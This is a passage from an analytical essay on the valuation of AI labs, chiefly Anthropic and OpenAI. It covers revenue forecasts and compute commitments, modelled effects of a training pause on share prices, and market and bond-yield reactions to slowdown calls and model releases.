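Anthropic's internal forecasts reportedly put its 2028 revenue at $190 billion to $200 billion. Stanciuc describes Goldman's forecast as well ahead of this, though the two are for different years. If Anthropic earns as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion. Revenue would then have to grow 97 per cent a year to reach $195 billion in 2028, and 87 per cent a year after that to reach Goldman's $685 billion in 2030. Both forecasts therefore assume that revenue almost doubles every year. Anthropic was also preparing to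 sell shares, so neither forecast is an independent check on the other.

Even revenue of $195 billion in 2028 doesn't easily support the offer price. *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?* (Etzioni, 2026) includes a calculator that values the company from its 2028 revenue, its profit margin and the earnings multiple investors pay. With revenue of $195 billion, a 25 per cent margin and a multiple of 25, Anthropic would be worth $1.22 trillion in 2028. An investor who paid more than that in 2026 is counting on growth after 2028 or on a higher multiple.

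New Constructs, a stock research firm, is far more pessimistic. Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, reports that the firm values Anthropic at as little as $144 billion. For that valuation, it assumes that growth slows to 20 per cent a year from 2028 and the margin rises to 20 per cent over ten years. A middle case with growth of 36 per cent gives $1.1 trillion, a figure newspapers quoted much less often.

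New Constructs' $144 billion valuation of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. Even its worst case gives Anthropic an after-tax operating profit of $89 billion in 2035, as much as Meta made over the past year. At 15 times earnings, Anthropic would then be worth $1.3 trillion, or about $480 billion today at a required return of 12 per cent. New Constructs must be assuming very heavy spending before 2035 or a very low multiple afterwards. Its doubt that Anthropic has "a viable business" is also odd, given that profit. The firm sells research, and harsh language may help it do so.

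New Constructs calculated that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035, three times Damodaran's figure for the same price.

| | Revenue needed | After-tax operating margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, in ten years | $1.2 trillion | 30% | $360 billion |
| New Constructs, in 2035 | $3.6 trillion | 10% | $358 billion |

They agree almost exactly about the profit but disagree about how much of each dollar of sales a lab can keep, and so mostly about competition. This supports Phalippou's complaint that the inputs matter more than the mathematics.

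### Better models or wider use

Of these forecasters, only Amodei says plainly that growth depends on better models. He told Dwarkesh Patel that it was hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest path he considers plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028. AI systems as capable as a country of geniuses arrive that year and raise revenue to trillions over the next two years. He gives no other reason for the jump.

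Damodaran's August calculation depends less directly on better models. He divides the market into mass-market AI, where products are basic and the cheapest supplier wins, and premium AI, which does difficult tasks or replaces highly paid workers. He gave Anthropic a premium margin of 30 per cent, which assumes that its models will continue to do work that cheaper ones can't, or that its customers will find it hard to leave. At the 20 per cent margin he gives the whole industry, Anthropic would need $1.8 trillion of revenue instead of $1.2 trillion. His October forecast depends on the size of the market and Anthropic's share of it, and either could grow through better models or wider use.

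Goldman's figures divide revenue by type of customer, so they don't show whether demand depends on model capability or on deployment. Business customers supply 86 per cent of the total, but a business can buy a coding agent or a cheap office licence. The rise in computing would be more informative if Goldman had separated computing for customers, which grows when they use AI more, from computing for training, which grows when a lab builds better models.

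New Constructs is pessimistic because of prices, arguing that competition from open-source models makes it hard for companies selling closed models to earn a profit. This argument is about relative capability, and it could be right even if demand for AI grows enormously. In that case, wider use would help customers and data centre owners more than it would help Anthropic's shareholders.

### When demand arrives late

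If demand comes late, shareholders can wait for it, but a company that has committed to paying for computing may not be able to. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this whether or not anyone uses its models. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and Singh's later figure, from the time of the listing, is $900.9 billion.

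At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic has promised its suppliers almost 60 times that amount. The company has been offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which makes its revenue safer but reduces its margin.

In the interview, covered in Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Fortune, February 2026), Amodei described how a lab could buy too much computing. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion in January. Had he assumed that growth would continue, he would have forecast an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He could have ordered computing to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. If the growth came a year late, or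 revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

In his simplified account of a lab's profit, the lab buys $100 billion of computing, plans to use half for training and half for customers, and earns $150 billion from the customers' half. It has to choose the total in advance, but demand determines how much of it customers use. The first row below is his example, and the others apply the same ratio to different levels of demand.

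| Revenue | Computing used for customers | Left for research | Profit before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

On this account, a lab makes a profit if it underestimates demand or gets it right, and a loss if it overestimates. Researchers can train models on capacity that customers don't use, but that capacity brings in no money to pay the supplier.

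So far, Anthropic's revenue has kept up with the tenfold path, which would have taken it to about $68 billion by the end of October. Sacra estimated it at $80 billion. But in the third quarter it grew at a rate equal to 4.7 times a year, close to the slower rate in his warning.

A hypothetical schedule shows how much delay in revenue growth Anthropic might survive. Suppose it starts with $213 billion in cash, has $800 billion of commitments falling due evenly over five years, and has other costs of $20 billion a year. Its revenue is supposed to rise from $80 billion to $130 billion in 2027 and $195 billion in 2028.

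| Demand | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Cash at its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $130 billion | $195 billion | Higher | Higher | $163 billion |
| One year late | $80 billion | $130 billion | $195 billion | Higher | $63 billion |
| Two years late | $80 billion | $80 billion | $130 billion | $195 billion | −$37 billion |

With these numbers, Anthropic survives a one-year delay in demand but not a two-year delay, even though the same demand eventually arrives in every case. The real payments probably start smaller and grow, which would give Anthropic more time at first and less later. If the payments were spread over eight years, Anthropic would need $120 billion a year to cover its costs instead of $180 billion, and it would survive either delay.

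Anthropic could also borrow, sell more shares, or rent out spare capacity. Damodaran gives its bond rating as BB+, one step below investment grade, and expects the company to argue that a large listed firm can always raise new money. But if demand for AI came late, when Anthropic would most need the money, lenders would grow cautious, its share price would fall, and other labs would also have spare capacity to rent out. Several suppliers own Anthropic shares, which would give them a reason to accept later payment, but late demand would leave them short of money too.

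This risk matters to investors who hold the deployment-bound view. They may be right that today's models are good enough and that organisations need five more years to adapt, but wrong to assume that the company can wait that long.

### OpenAI's lost premium

In 2025, investors valued OpenAI far above Anthropic, although Anthropic's models were about as good. They now value Anthropic above OpenAI, even though ChatGPT has grown to 1.2 billion weekly users. This suggests that the earlier gap wasn't due to investors caring more about ChatGPT's consumer brand than about advanced capability.

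| | OpenAI | Anthropic, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026, trades in existing shares | $908 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| OpenAI's autumn funding round and Anthropic's offer price | $1.25 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Anthropic's close on 30 November | No new price | $1.92 trillion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) makes the same comparison at the offer price. Private funding rounds normally count all options, so Anthropic's fully diluted value is the fair one to compare with OpenAI's. Counting only Anthropic's outstanding shares gives $1.11 trillion at the offer price, which would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was still ahead.

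The explanation was weak even in 2025. OpenAI earned almost three times as much revenue as Anthropic that year, which would have justified a much higher valuation whatever investors thought of the brand. Revenue also explains much of the reversal. OpenAI is valued at about 25 times its run-rate revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic, with run-rate revenue of $80 billion, was valued at about 19 times revenue at its offer price and 24 times at its price on 30 November. Investors were paying at least as much per dollar of revenue for OpenAI as for Anthropic, though Anthropic's gross reporting makes its multiple look lower.

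So the reversal disproves the claim that a consumer brand was worth more to investors than anything else, but it doesn't show that they now pay for capability. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by selling more to businesses, and those sales grew both because its models improved and because customers found more uses for them. Amodei told Patel that business revenue is "less fickle than consumer" and earns better margins. If investors fully agreed with him, they would pay clearly more for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for OpenAI's. They may think ChatGPT's free users, who each bring in less than a dollar of advertising a year, will be worth much more later.

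OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is also less reliable than a share price on an exchange. The company cut its fundraising target from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and some investors reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). By early November it had secured about $11 billion. Since buyers at that price were scarce, a public sale of OpenAI's shares might have valued it lower and widened Anthropic's lead.

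## What a capability pause would do to AI share prices

Much of the revenue that investors expect AI labs to earn in five years would come from models that nobody has trained yet. A capability pause, meaning a halt or sharp slowdown in training more capable models while existing ones stay in use, would eliminate the revenue that depends on better models. Labs could still earn revenue from today's models as customers learn to use them. If demand depends mostly on model capability, the labs' shares would lose much of their value. If it depends mostly on customers' ability to deploy the models, the labs could keep growing, though they might lose profit to rivals.

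### How a pause would reach share prices

The most direct effect of a pause would be lost sales. A drug company waiting for a model that can predict clinical trial results wouldn't sign a contract, and programmers wouldn't hand over the long jobs that today's agents fail at. Labs would also lose the chance to charge high prices during the few months when only their newest model can do a job.

A lab would save money on training. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab that could return the half of its computing used for training would double its profit from $50 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic couldn't return computing quickly, because it has committed to paying for it years ahead. But it could stop buying computing at short notice and use the capacity freed from training to serve customers.

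If every lab stopped training at once, the price of renting computing power would fall, which would hurt chipmakers most. Suppose a hyperscaler's customers use half of its capacity for training and half for running finished models. If training falls by 90 per cent, 45 per cent of the capacity becomes free. Even if use of finished models grew by 40 per cent a year, it would take almost two years to fill that capacity. Until then, the hyperscaler would need new chips only to replace old ones, so its chip supplier could lose most of its orders even while AI use kept growing.

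Hyperscalers could do better than their suppliers. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who expects hyperscalers to stop building data centres if progress slows. Their revenue could then keep rising while their construction spending fell. Luria compares this with Amazon after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses but kept using the ones it had, which raised its cash flow. His argument works only if the AI labs keep paying to rent the data centres. A hyperscaler that built them mainly for training could be left with empty ones.

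A pause might also lower interest rates. AI companies borrow large sums to build data centres, and people who expect AI to make them richer have less reason to save. If a pause led companies to borrow less and people to save more, rates would fall and distant profits would be worth more today. Steady, the invented company worth $143 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent, would be worth $167 billion at 9 per cent. A company outside AI could therefore gain from a pause, as long as a slower economy didn't reduce its sales too much.

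The labs' lead would shrink if their rivals kept improving. In the earlier pricing example, a lab could charge up to $15 for a job that an open-weight model did slightly worse for $5. Once the open-weight model does the job equally well, the lab can charge only $5, and customers have to use it three times as much to keep its revenue level. So a lab could lose revenue in a pause even if demand depends entirely on deployment and customers keep finding new uses for AI.

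### One lab, the whole industry or every country

The size of these effects depends on who stops.

| | Who stops training | What rivals do | Orders for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's delay | One company, for weeks or months | Carry on, and may overtake it | Hardly change |
| Industry-wide slowdown | The leading labs, by agreement or national law | Labs outside the agreement catch up | Fall, unless those labs buy more |
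| Enforced international halt | Everyone above a set level of capability | Catch up to the limit and stop there | Fall furthest |

Anthropic announced its own delay in November 2026, putting off its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values.

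A six-week delay would barely lower a company's value if nothing else changed. If the $1.4 trillion company in the earlier valuation reached its revenue target six weeks late, an investor who wants 12 per cent a year would value it 1.3 per cent lower, or about $18 billion less. The larger risk is that customers leave during the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

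An agreement among the leading labs would remove some of that risk, but only while they all kept to it. Luria told Roytburg that the labs would either all race or all slow down, and that no slowdown had begun, since none had announced a moratorium on training. Dan Ives, another analyst, said that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, and that Chinese labs weren't slowing down. One of them, Z.AI, had just raised $5 billion. If Ives is right, chipmakers would lose some orders from the leading labs but gain others from the labs catching up.

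An international halt would leave no such gap for outsiders, but it could still erase the leaders' advantage. If the rules set a fixed limit on capability, every lab below the limit could keep training until it reached it. Several companies would then sell equally capable models and compete mostly on price. Google and Microsoft would be in a strong position because they already sell other software to most of the customers. Labs could protect some of their profit by building better products around existing models or, if the rules allowed it, by training narrow models for tasks such as predicting protein shapes.

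Lotz reports that Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", although he wants development to slow. A complete pause would hurt the company he runs, but enforcing one would indeed be difficult, because an agency would have to monitor large data centres in every country that has them.

### The $1.4 trillion company without new models

The company in the earlier valuation needs its revenue to grow by 42 per cent a year for five years. If a pause lasts all five years and the net margin, earnings multiple and required return stay the same, the company's value depends only on how fast revenue can grow with existing models.

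| Revenue growth per year | Revenue in five years | Value today | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42%, as the price requires | $395 billion | $1.40 trillion | None |
| 40% | $365 billion | $1.29 trillion | −8% |
| 30% | $252 billion | $0.89 trillion | −36% |
| 20% | $169 billion | $0.60 trillion | −57% |

If today's models are badly underused, growth during a pause might be near 40 per cent, and the pause would hardly affect share prices. If customers are waiting for better models, growth might be 20 per cent or less. No leading lab has gone long enough without a new model to show which estimate is closer. Growth of 20 per cent would be fast for most companies, but shareholders who had bought at a price that assumed 42 per cent would lose more than half their money.

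The table leaves out the money a lab would save on training. If the lab permanently saved a tenth of its revenue this way, its net margin would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent, assuming a tax rate of 21 per cent. It would then be worth $1.70 trillion with revenue growth of 40 per cent, which is more than before the pause, but only $0.79 trillion with growth of 20 per cent, which is still a loss of 44 per cent.

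Savings that last only two years are worth far less. If the company saved $20 billion a year during a two-year pause, the savings would be worth about $34 billion today, or 2.4 per cent of its value. Investors would also have to believe that the company could keep the money even though rivals with the same savings could cut their prices.

The multiple could fall too. Investors who pay 25 times earnings in five years' time will expect fast growth to continue after that. If a pause made them doubt it and they paid 14 times earnings, as for Steady, the company would be worth $0.72 trillion even with growth of 40 per cent. Its value would be 48 per cent lower, although its revenue would be within 8 per cent of the target. A shareholder who holds the deployment-bound view therefore needs today's models to support growth for much longer than five years.

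A short pause does less harm if growth recovers. Two years of growth at 20 per cent, followed by three at 42 per cent, would reduce the value by 29 per cent at the original multiple. If growth slowed only to 40 per cent for those two years, the loss would be 3 per cent. Customers might also spend faster once better models arrived, which would recover part of the loss.

### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

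In May 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey published a model of how a pause would affect the whole American stock market. He assumes that in late 2027 governments come to see AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. During the pause, spending on training falls by 90 per cent and capability improves at a fifth of its former speed. Afterwards, moderate regulation holds progress to half of what it would be without any rules.

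| | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −69% | −64% |
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56% | −50% |
| Companies selling AI applications | $4 trillion | −44% | −34% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34% | −24% |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12% | −1% |
| Whole index | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

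McCluskey expects markets to overreact at first, partly because investors who bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell. In his scenario, companies outside AI therefore lose 12 per cent at once and recover almost all of it within a year. The labs recover very little because they have lost growth that investors were counting on. His starting value for the labs already looks low, because Anthropic's fully diluted value and OpenAI's latest private valuation together came to about $3.2 trillion at the end of November 2026, more than a year before his pause begins.

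The model includes a setting that McCluskey calls training dependence, which is the share of AI's expected near-term economic value that requires new frontier training runs. This setting corresponds closely to the disagreement about capability and deployment.

| Training dependence | Fall in the S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.2% | 26.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 34.1% |
| 0.8 | 31.2% | 38.9% |

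Moving from one end of this range to the other changes the index's fall by nine percentage points, or about $6.5 trillion. But even when existing models can provide three quarters of the value, the index falls by more than a fifth. McCluskey gives no such breakdown for the labs. Their shares would probably depend more on this setting, since hyperscalers also earn money from ordinary cloud services and advertising.

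The length of the pause hardly matters in his results. The index falls by 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent for a four-year pause. This is hard to reconcile with his revenue forecast, in which losing one year of growth would cut 2040 AI revenue by 29 per cent. Most of the fall in share prices probably comes from the initial panic and the lasting regulation he expects afterwards.

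The forecast without a pause is extreme. AI revenue rises from $570 billion in 2026 to $201 trillion in 2040, four times Patel's figure of $50 trillion for the world's yearly wages. McCluskey also assumes that economic growth would rise to 30 per cent a year by 2040. If US growth climbed steadily to that rate from 3 per cent in 2028, the country's $30 trillion economy would grow almost sevenfold, to about $205 trillion. AI revenue would then be nearly as large as the US economy, though smaller relative to the world's.

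McCluskey presents the 30 per cent mainly as a guess at what investors will believe by 2028. The guess matters because a pause can remove only the growth already included in share prices. So far, bond investors don't seem to share the belief. His model has interest rates of 11 per cent in 2029 without a pause and 7 per cent with one. On 4 December 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Investors who expected rates of 11 per cent within three years would be unlikely to lend for ten years at about 5 per cent.

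The model's figure for the AI sector's implied loss of market value, $840 trillion, can't be right. It is more than eleven times the value of all the companies in the table, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. McCluskey's write-up doesn't explain the figure, but it is almost exactly 7.5 times the $112 trillion he gives for the present value of lost AI revenue, so he may have multiplied that sum by a price-to-sales ratio. That ratio is meant for a single year's revenue, because it already allows for growth in later years. Applying it to thirteen years of revenue would count the same future revenue many times. The falls in the table add up to $20 trillion, so they don't seem to depend on this figure.

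One of McCluskey's readers thought that he was confusing the stock market with the economy, and added that investors who sell AI shares usually buy something else. If they do, other companies' shares might rise during a pause, or at least fall by less than 12 per cent. The counterargument is that a sudden loss of $16 trillion in AI shares would force many investors to sell whatever they could.

Another reader argued that only replacing human labour on a huge scale could justify the labs' valuations, and that voters would turn against AI if this happened. If so, a pause is most likely in the same conditions that would make the shares most valuable. An investor who estimates a lab's value from its best years and then subtracts a small amount for regulation, as if it were a separate risk, would be too optimistic.

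A third reader asked how probable McCluskey thought his scenario was. McCluskey says only that he considers a pause more likely than most people do. The probability matters as much as the size of the fall. If a pause would cut the labs' value by 69 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of one should lower their value today by about 7 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance should lower it by about 28 per cent.

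### Share prices after calls for slower development

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking for slower development of AI, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. The following Monday, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent in Tokyo, according to Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*. In New York, Micron fell about 7 per cent, Nvidia more than 3 per cent and Amazon slightly. Micron recovered to close about 5 per cent down, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

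Roytburg noticed that shares in three of the biggest chip buyers rose that morning while others fell. Alphabet gained almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 and Meta 1.4. This fits Luria's view that a slowdown would let them save on construction. It fits McCluskey's model less well, since he expects hyperscalers to lose a third of their value. But he assumed an enforced halt, and the labs had only asked for a slower pace.

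A share price should move by the change in the probability of an event multiplied by the event's effect on the price. If a pause would cut the value of chipmakers' shares by 56 per cent, as in McCluskey's model, Nvidia's fall of 3.3 per cent would mean that investors had raised the probability of a pause by six percentage points. The same calculation for Micron gives nine points. The probability can't have risen by two different amounts, so either a pause would hurt Micron more than Nvidia or other news was moving prices. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year government bonds had touched 5 per cent.

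Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by then, so SoftBank shares were the closest thing to lab shares that investors could sell. They are a poor substitute, because their price also reflects SoftBank's debts and the many other companies it owns.

### Share prices after weak sales at OpenAI

On 4 December chip shares fell much further, this time after bad news about demand. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's revenue was well below the company's target. The table compares the two days, using morning prices for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon in September and closing prices for everything else.

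| | 14 September, calls for a slowdown | 4 December, weak sales at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.3% | −7.8% |
| AMD | −4% | More than −8% |
| Micron | About −5% | More than −4% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | More than −2% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | More than −3% |
| Amazon | −1.6% | −1.7% |
| SoftBank | −10% | −7% |
| Anthropic | Not yet listed | More than +4% |

Alphabet and Microsoft shares rose on the prospect of slower progress and fell on news of weak sales, as one would expect if investors think a hyperscaler can stop building but can't easily replace a customer who doesn't pay. Most of the December closing prices come from 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026).

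Nvidia's fall is harder to interpret because the company had also delayed its quarterly report and admitted to a serious weakness in its financial controls. 每日经济新闻 names OpenAI's sales as the immediate trigger for the day's losses, while The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) lists Nvidia's filing first. SoftBank's share price is a better guide to the effect of the OpenAI news. It was up 15 per cent earlier in the day and ended 7 per cent down after the report about OpenAI, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

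Anthropic's shares rose to a record high the same day. If investors had concluded that businesses were losing interest in AI altogether, those shares should have fallen too. Some investors probably expected Anthropic to win the customers that OpenAI was failing to attract. But Inquisitr had also reported the day before that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, and that funds tracking the index were expected to buy about $6 billion of its shares.

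Companies outside technology did better than chipmakers. Xinhua reports that health care and most other shares held up, even though official figures that morning showed the United States had lost 6,000 jobs in November. This gives some support to the reader who told McCluskey that money leaving AI goes elsewhere. But a one-day sell-off is a milder test than a pause that halves the value of the chip industry.

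### Anthropic's delay and its rising shares

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7 per cent higher when it announced its six-week delay on 30 November, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026) puts the gain in the company's market value at $190 billion. That gain is about ten times the $18 billion loss that six weeks of waiting would cause the invented company.

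정 mentions the view that the safety measures made investors trust the company more. This is possible, since a theft of its newest model or a serious accident could cost Anthropic much more than a short delay. But there are strong competing explanations. Over the weekend, people in the industry had been spreading rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) treats these rumours as a particularly important cause of the rise. Anthropic also published research on cryptography the same day. The rumours had started before the market opened, so the delay may not have caused even the first 7 per cent of the rise.

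Other share price moves fit the same explanation. Shares in the security company Palo Alto Networks rose 10 per cent, which makes sense if customers expected to need new protection but has no obvious connection with Anthropic's training schedule. Technology shares generally were also recovering from a bad month. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that Alphabet gained 7.35 per cent after the bank Jefferies praised its new model, Gemini Neon.

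Investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster, but that day's trading doesn't show whether they welcomed it. It is even weaker evidence of how they would react to a pause of several years. A lab can keep its customers, staff and most of its lead through a six-week delay, and the new research gave shareholders a reason to think Anthropic's models were still improving.

### Cheap progress and Nvidia's worst day

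Progress in AI caused Nvidia's shares to fall by 17 per cent on 27 January 2025. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that did nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests and cost far less to use. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value that day, at the time the largest one-day loss of any American company.

Nvidia's shares fell because investors feared that labs would need fewer chips to build good models. AI had become more capable for the money, so a chipmaker's share price is not a reliable measure of how much investors value better AI. Suppose a new method lets labs train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips. Chip orders for training would fall by 90 per cent if labs trained the same models as before, but would stay the same if the lower cost led them to do ten times as much training. Nvidia's shares later recovered and rose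 to new records, which suggests that investors came to expect greater use of AI rather than lower demand for chips.

The episode is relevant to a pause because software can improve without larger data centres. If an agency limited only how much computing labs could use, they would put more effort into methods like DeepSeek's. Capability would keep rising, which would benefit customers and perhaps the labs, but chipmakers would lose orders. If the agency limited capability itself, labs would instead use better methods to run existing models more cheaply.

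### Bond yields around new models

Several pieces of news affect prices on any single day, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) reduce this problem by averaging over 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They study the yields on American government bonds. A yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they discount future profits at a different rate. A safe bond's payments are fixed, so its price changes only when the discount rate does.

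Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year. The probability of a result this strong by chance was about 4 per cent over the 15 trading days on either side of each release, after allowing for the many bonds they examined. Over 30 days on either side, it was 13 per cent, which is too high to rule out chance.

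They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases, and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases that moved the date earlier, and they didn't rise significantly around the others.

Interest rates fell around model releases, which is surprising. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so rates should rise. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, an implausibly pessimistic response to three years of better technology.

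*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by the finance academics Howard Kung and James Paron and a co-author, offers a more cheerful explanation. When the economy grows faster, the American government collects much more tax and spends only a little more, so its bonds become safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt. Yields could therefore fall because investors expect AI to succeed. They could also fall if AI enriches people who already save a lot and who put part of their gains into bonds.

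The result also depends on which models one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 models, about half open-weight. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open-weight one. Across all 47, the effect was close to zero. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit, since the technology is similar in both cases, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

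Andrews and Farboodi also looked at shares and found no clear movement in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia around the releases. This doesn't show that better models are worthless to Nvidia, because investors expect new models every few months and a release moves the price only if it is better or worse than they expected. The test is also weak. If Nvidia's price typically moves by 3 per cent a day, it will typically drift by about 23 per cent over 61 trading days. Averaging 30 non-overlapping windows reduces this to about 4 per cent, so an average reaction of less than 8 or 9 per cent would be hard to tell from chance. Many of the actual windows overlap, which weakens the test further.

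The bond evidence matters for a pause mainly because yields affect the discount rate. In McCluskey's analysis, a pause lowers interest rates, which softens the fall in share prices. If good news about AI lowers yields, as Andrews and Farboodi found, a pause might raise them, and AI companies would face a higher discount rate as well as slower growth. But yields barely moved around the 13 disappointing releases, which are the closest thing to a pause in their data.
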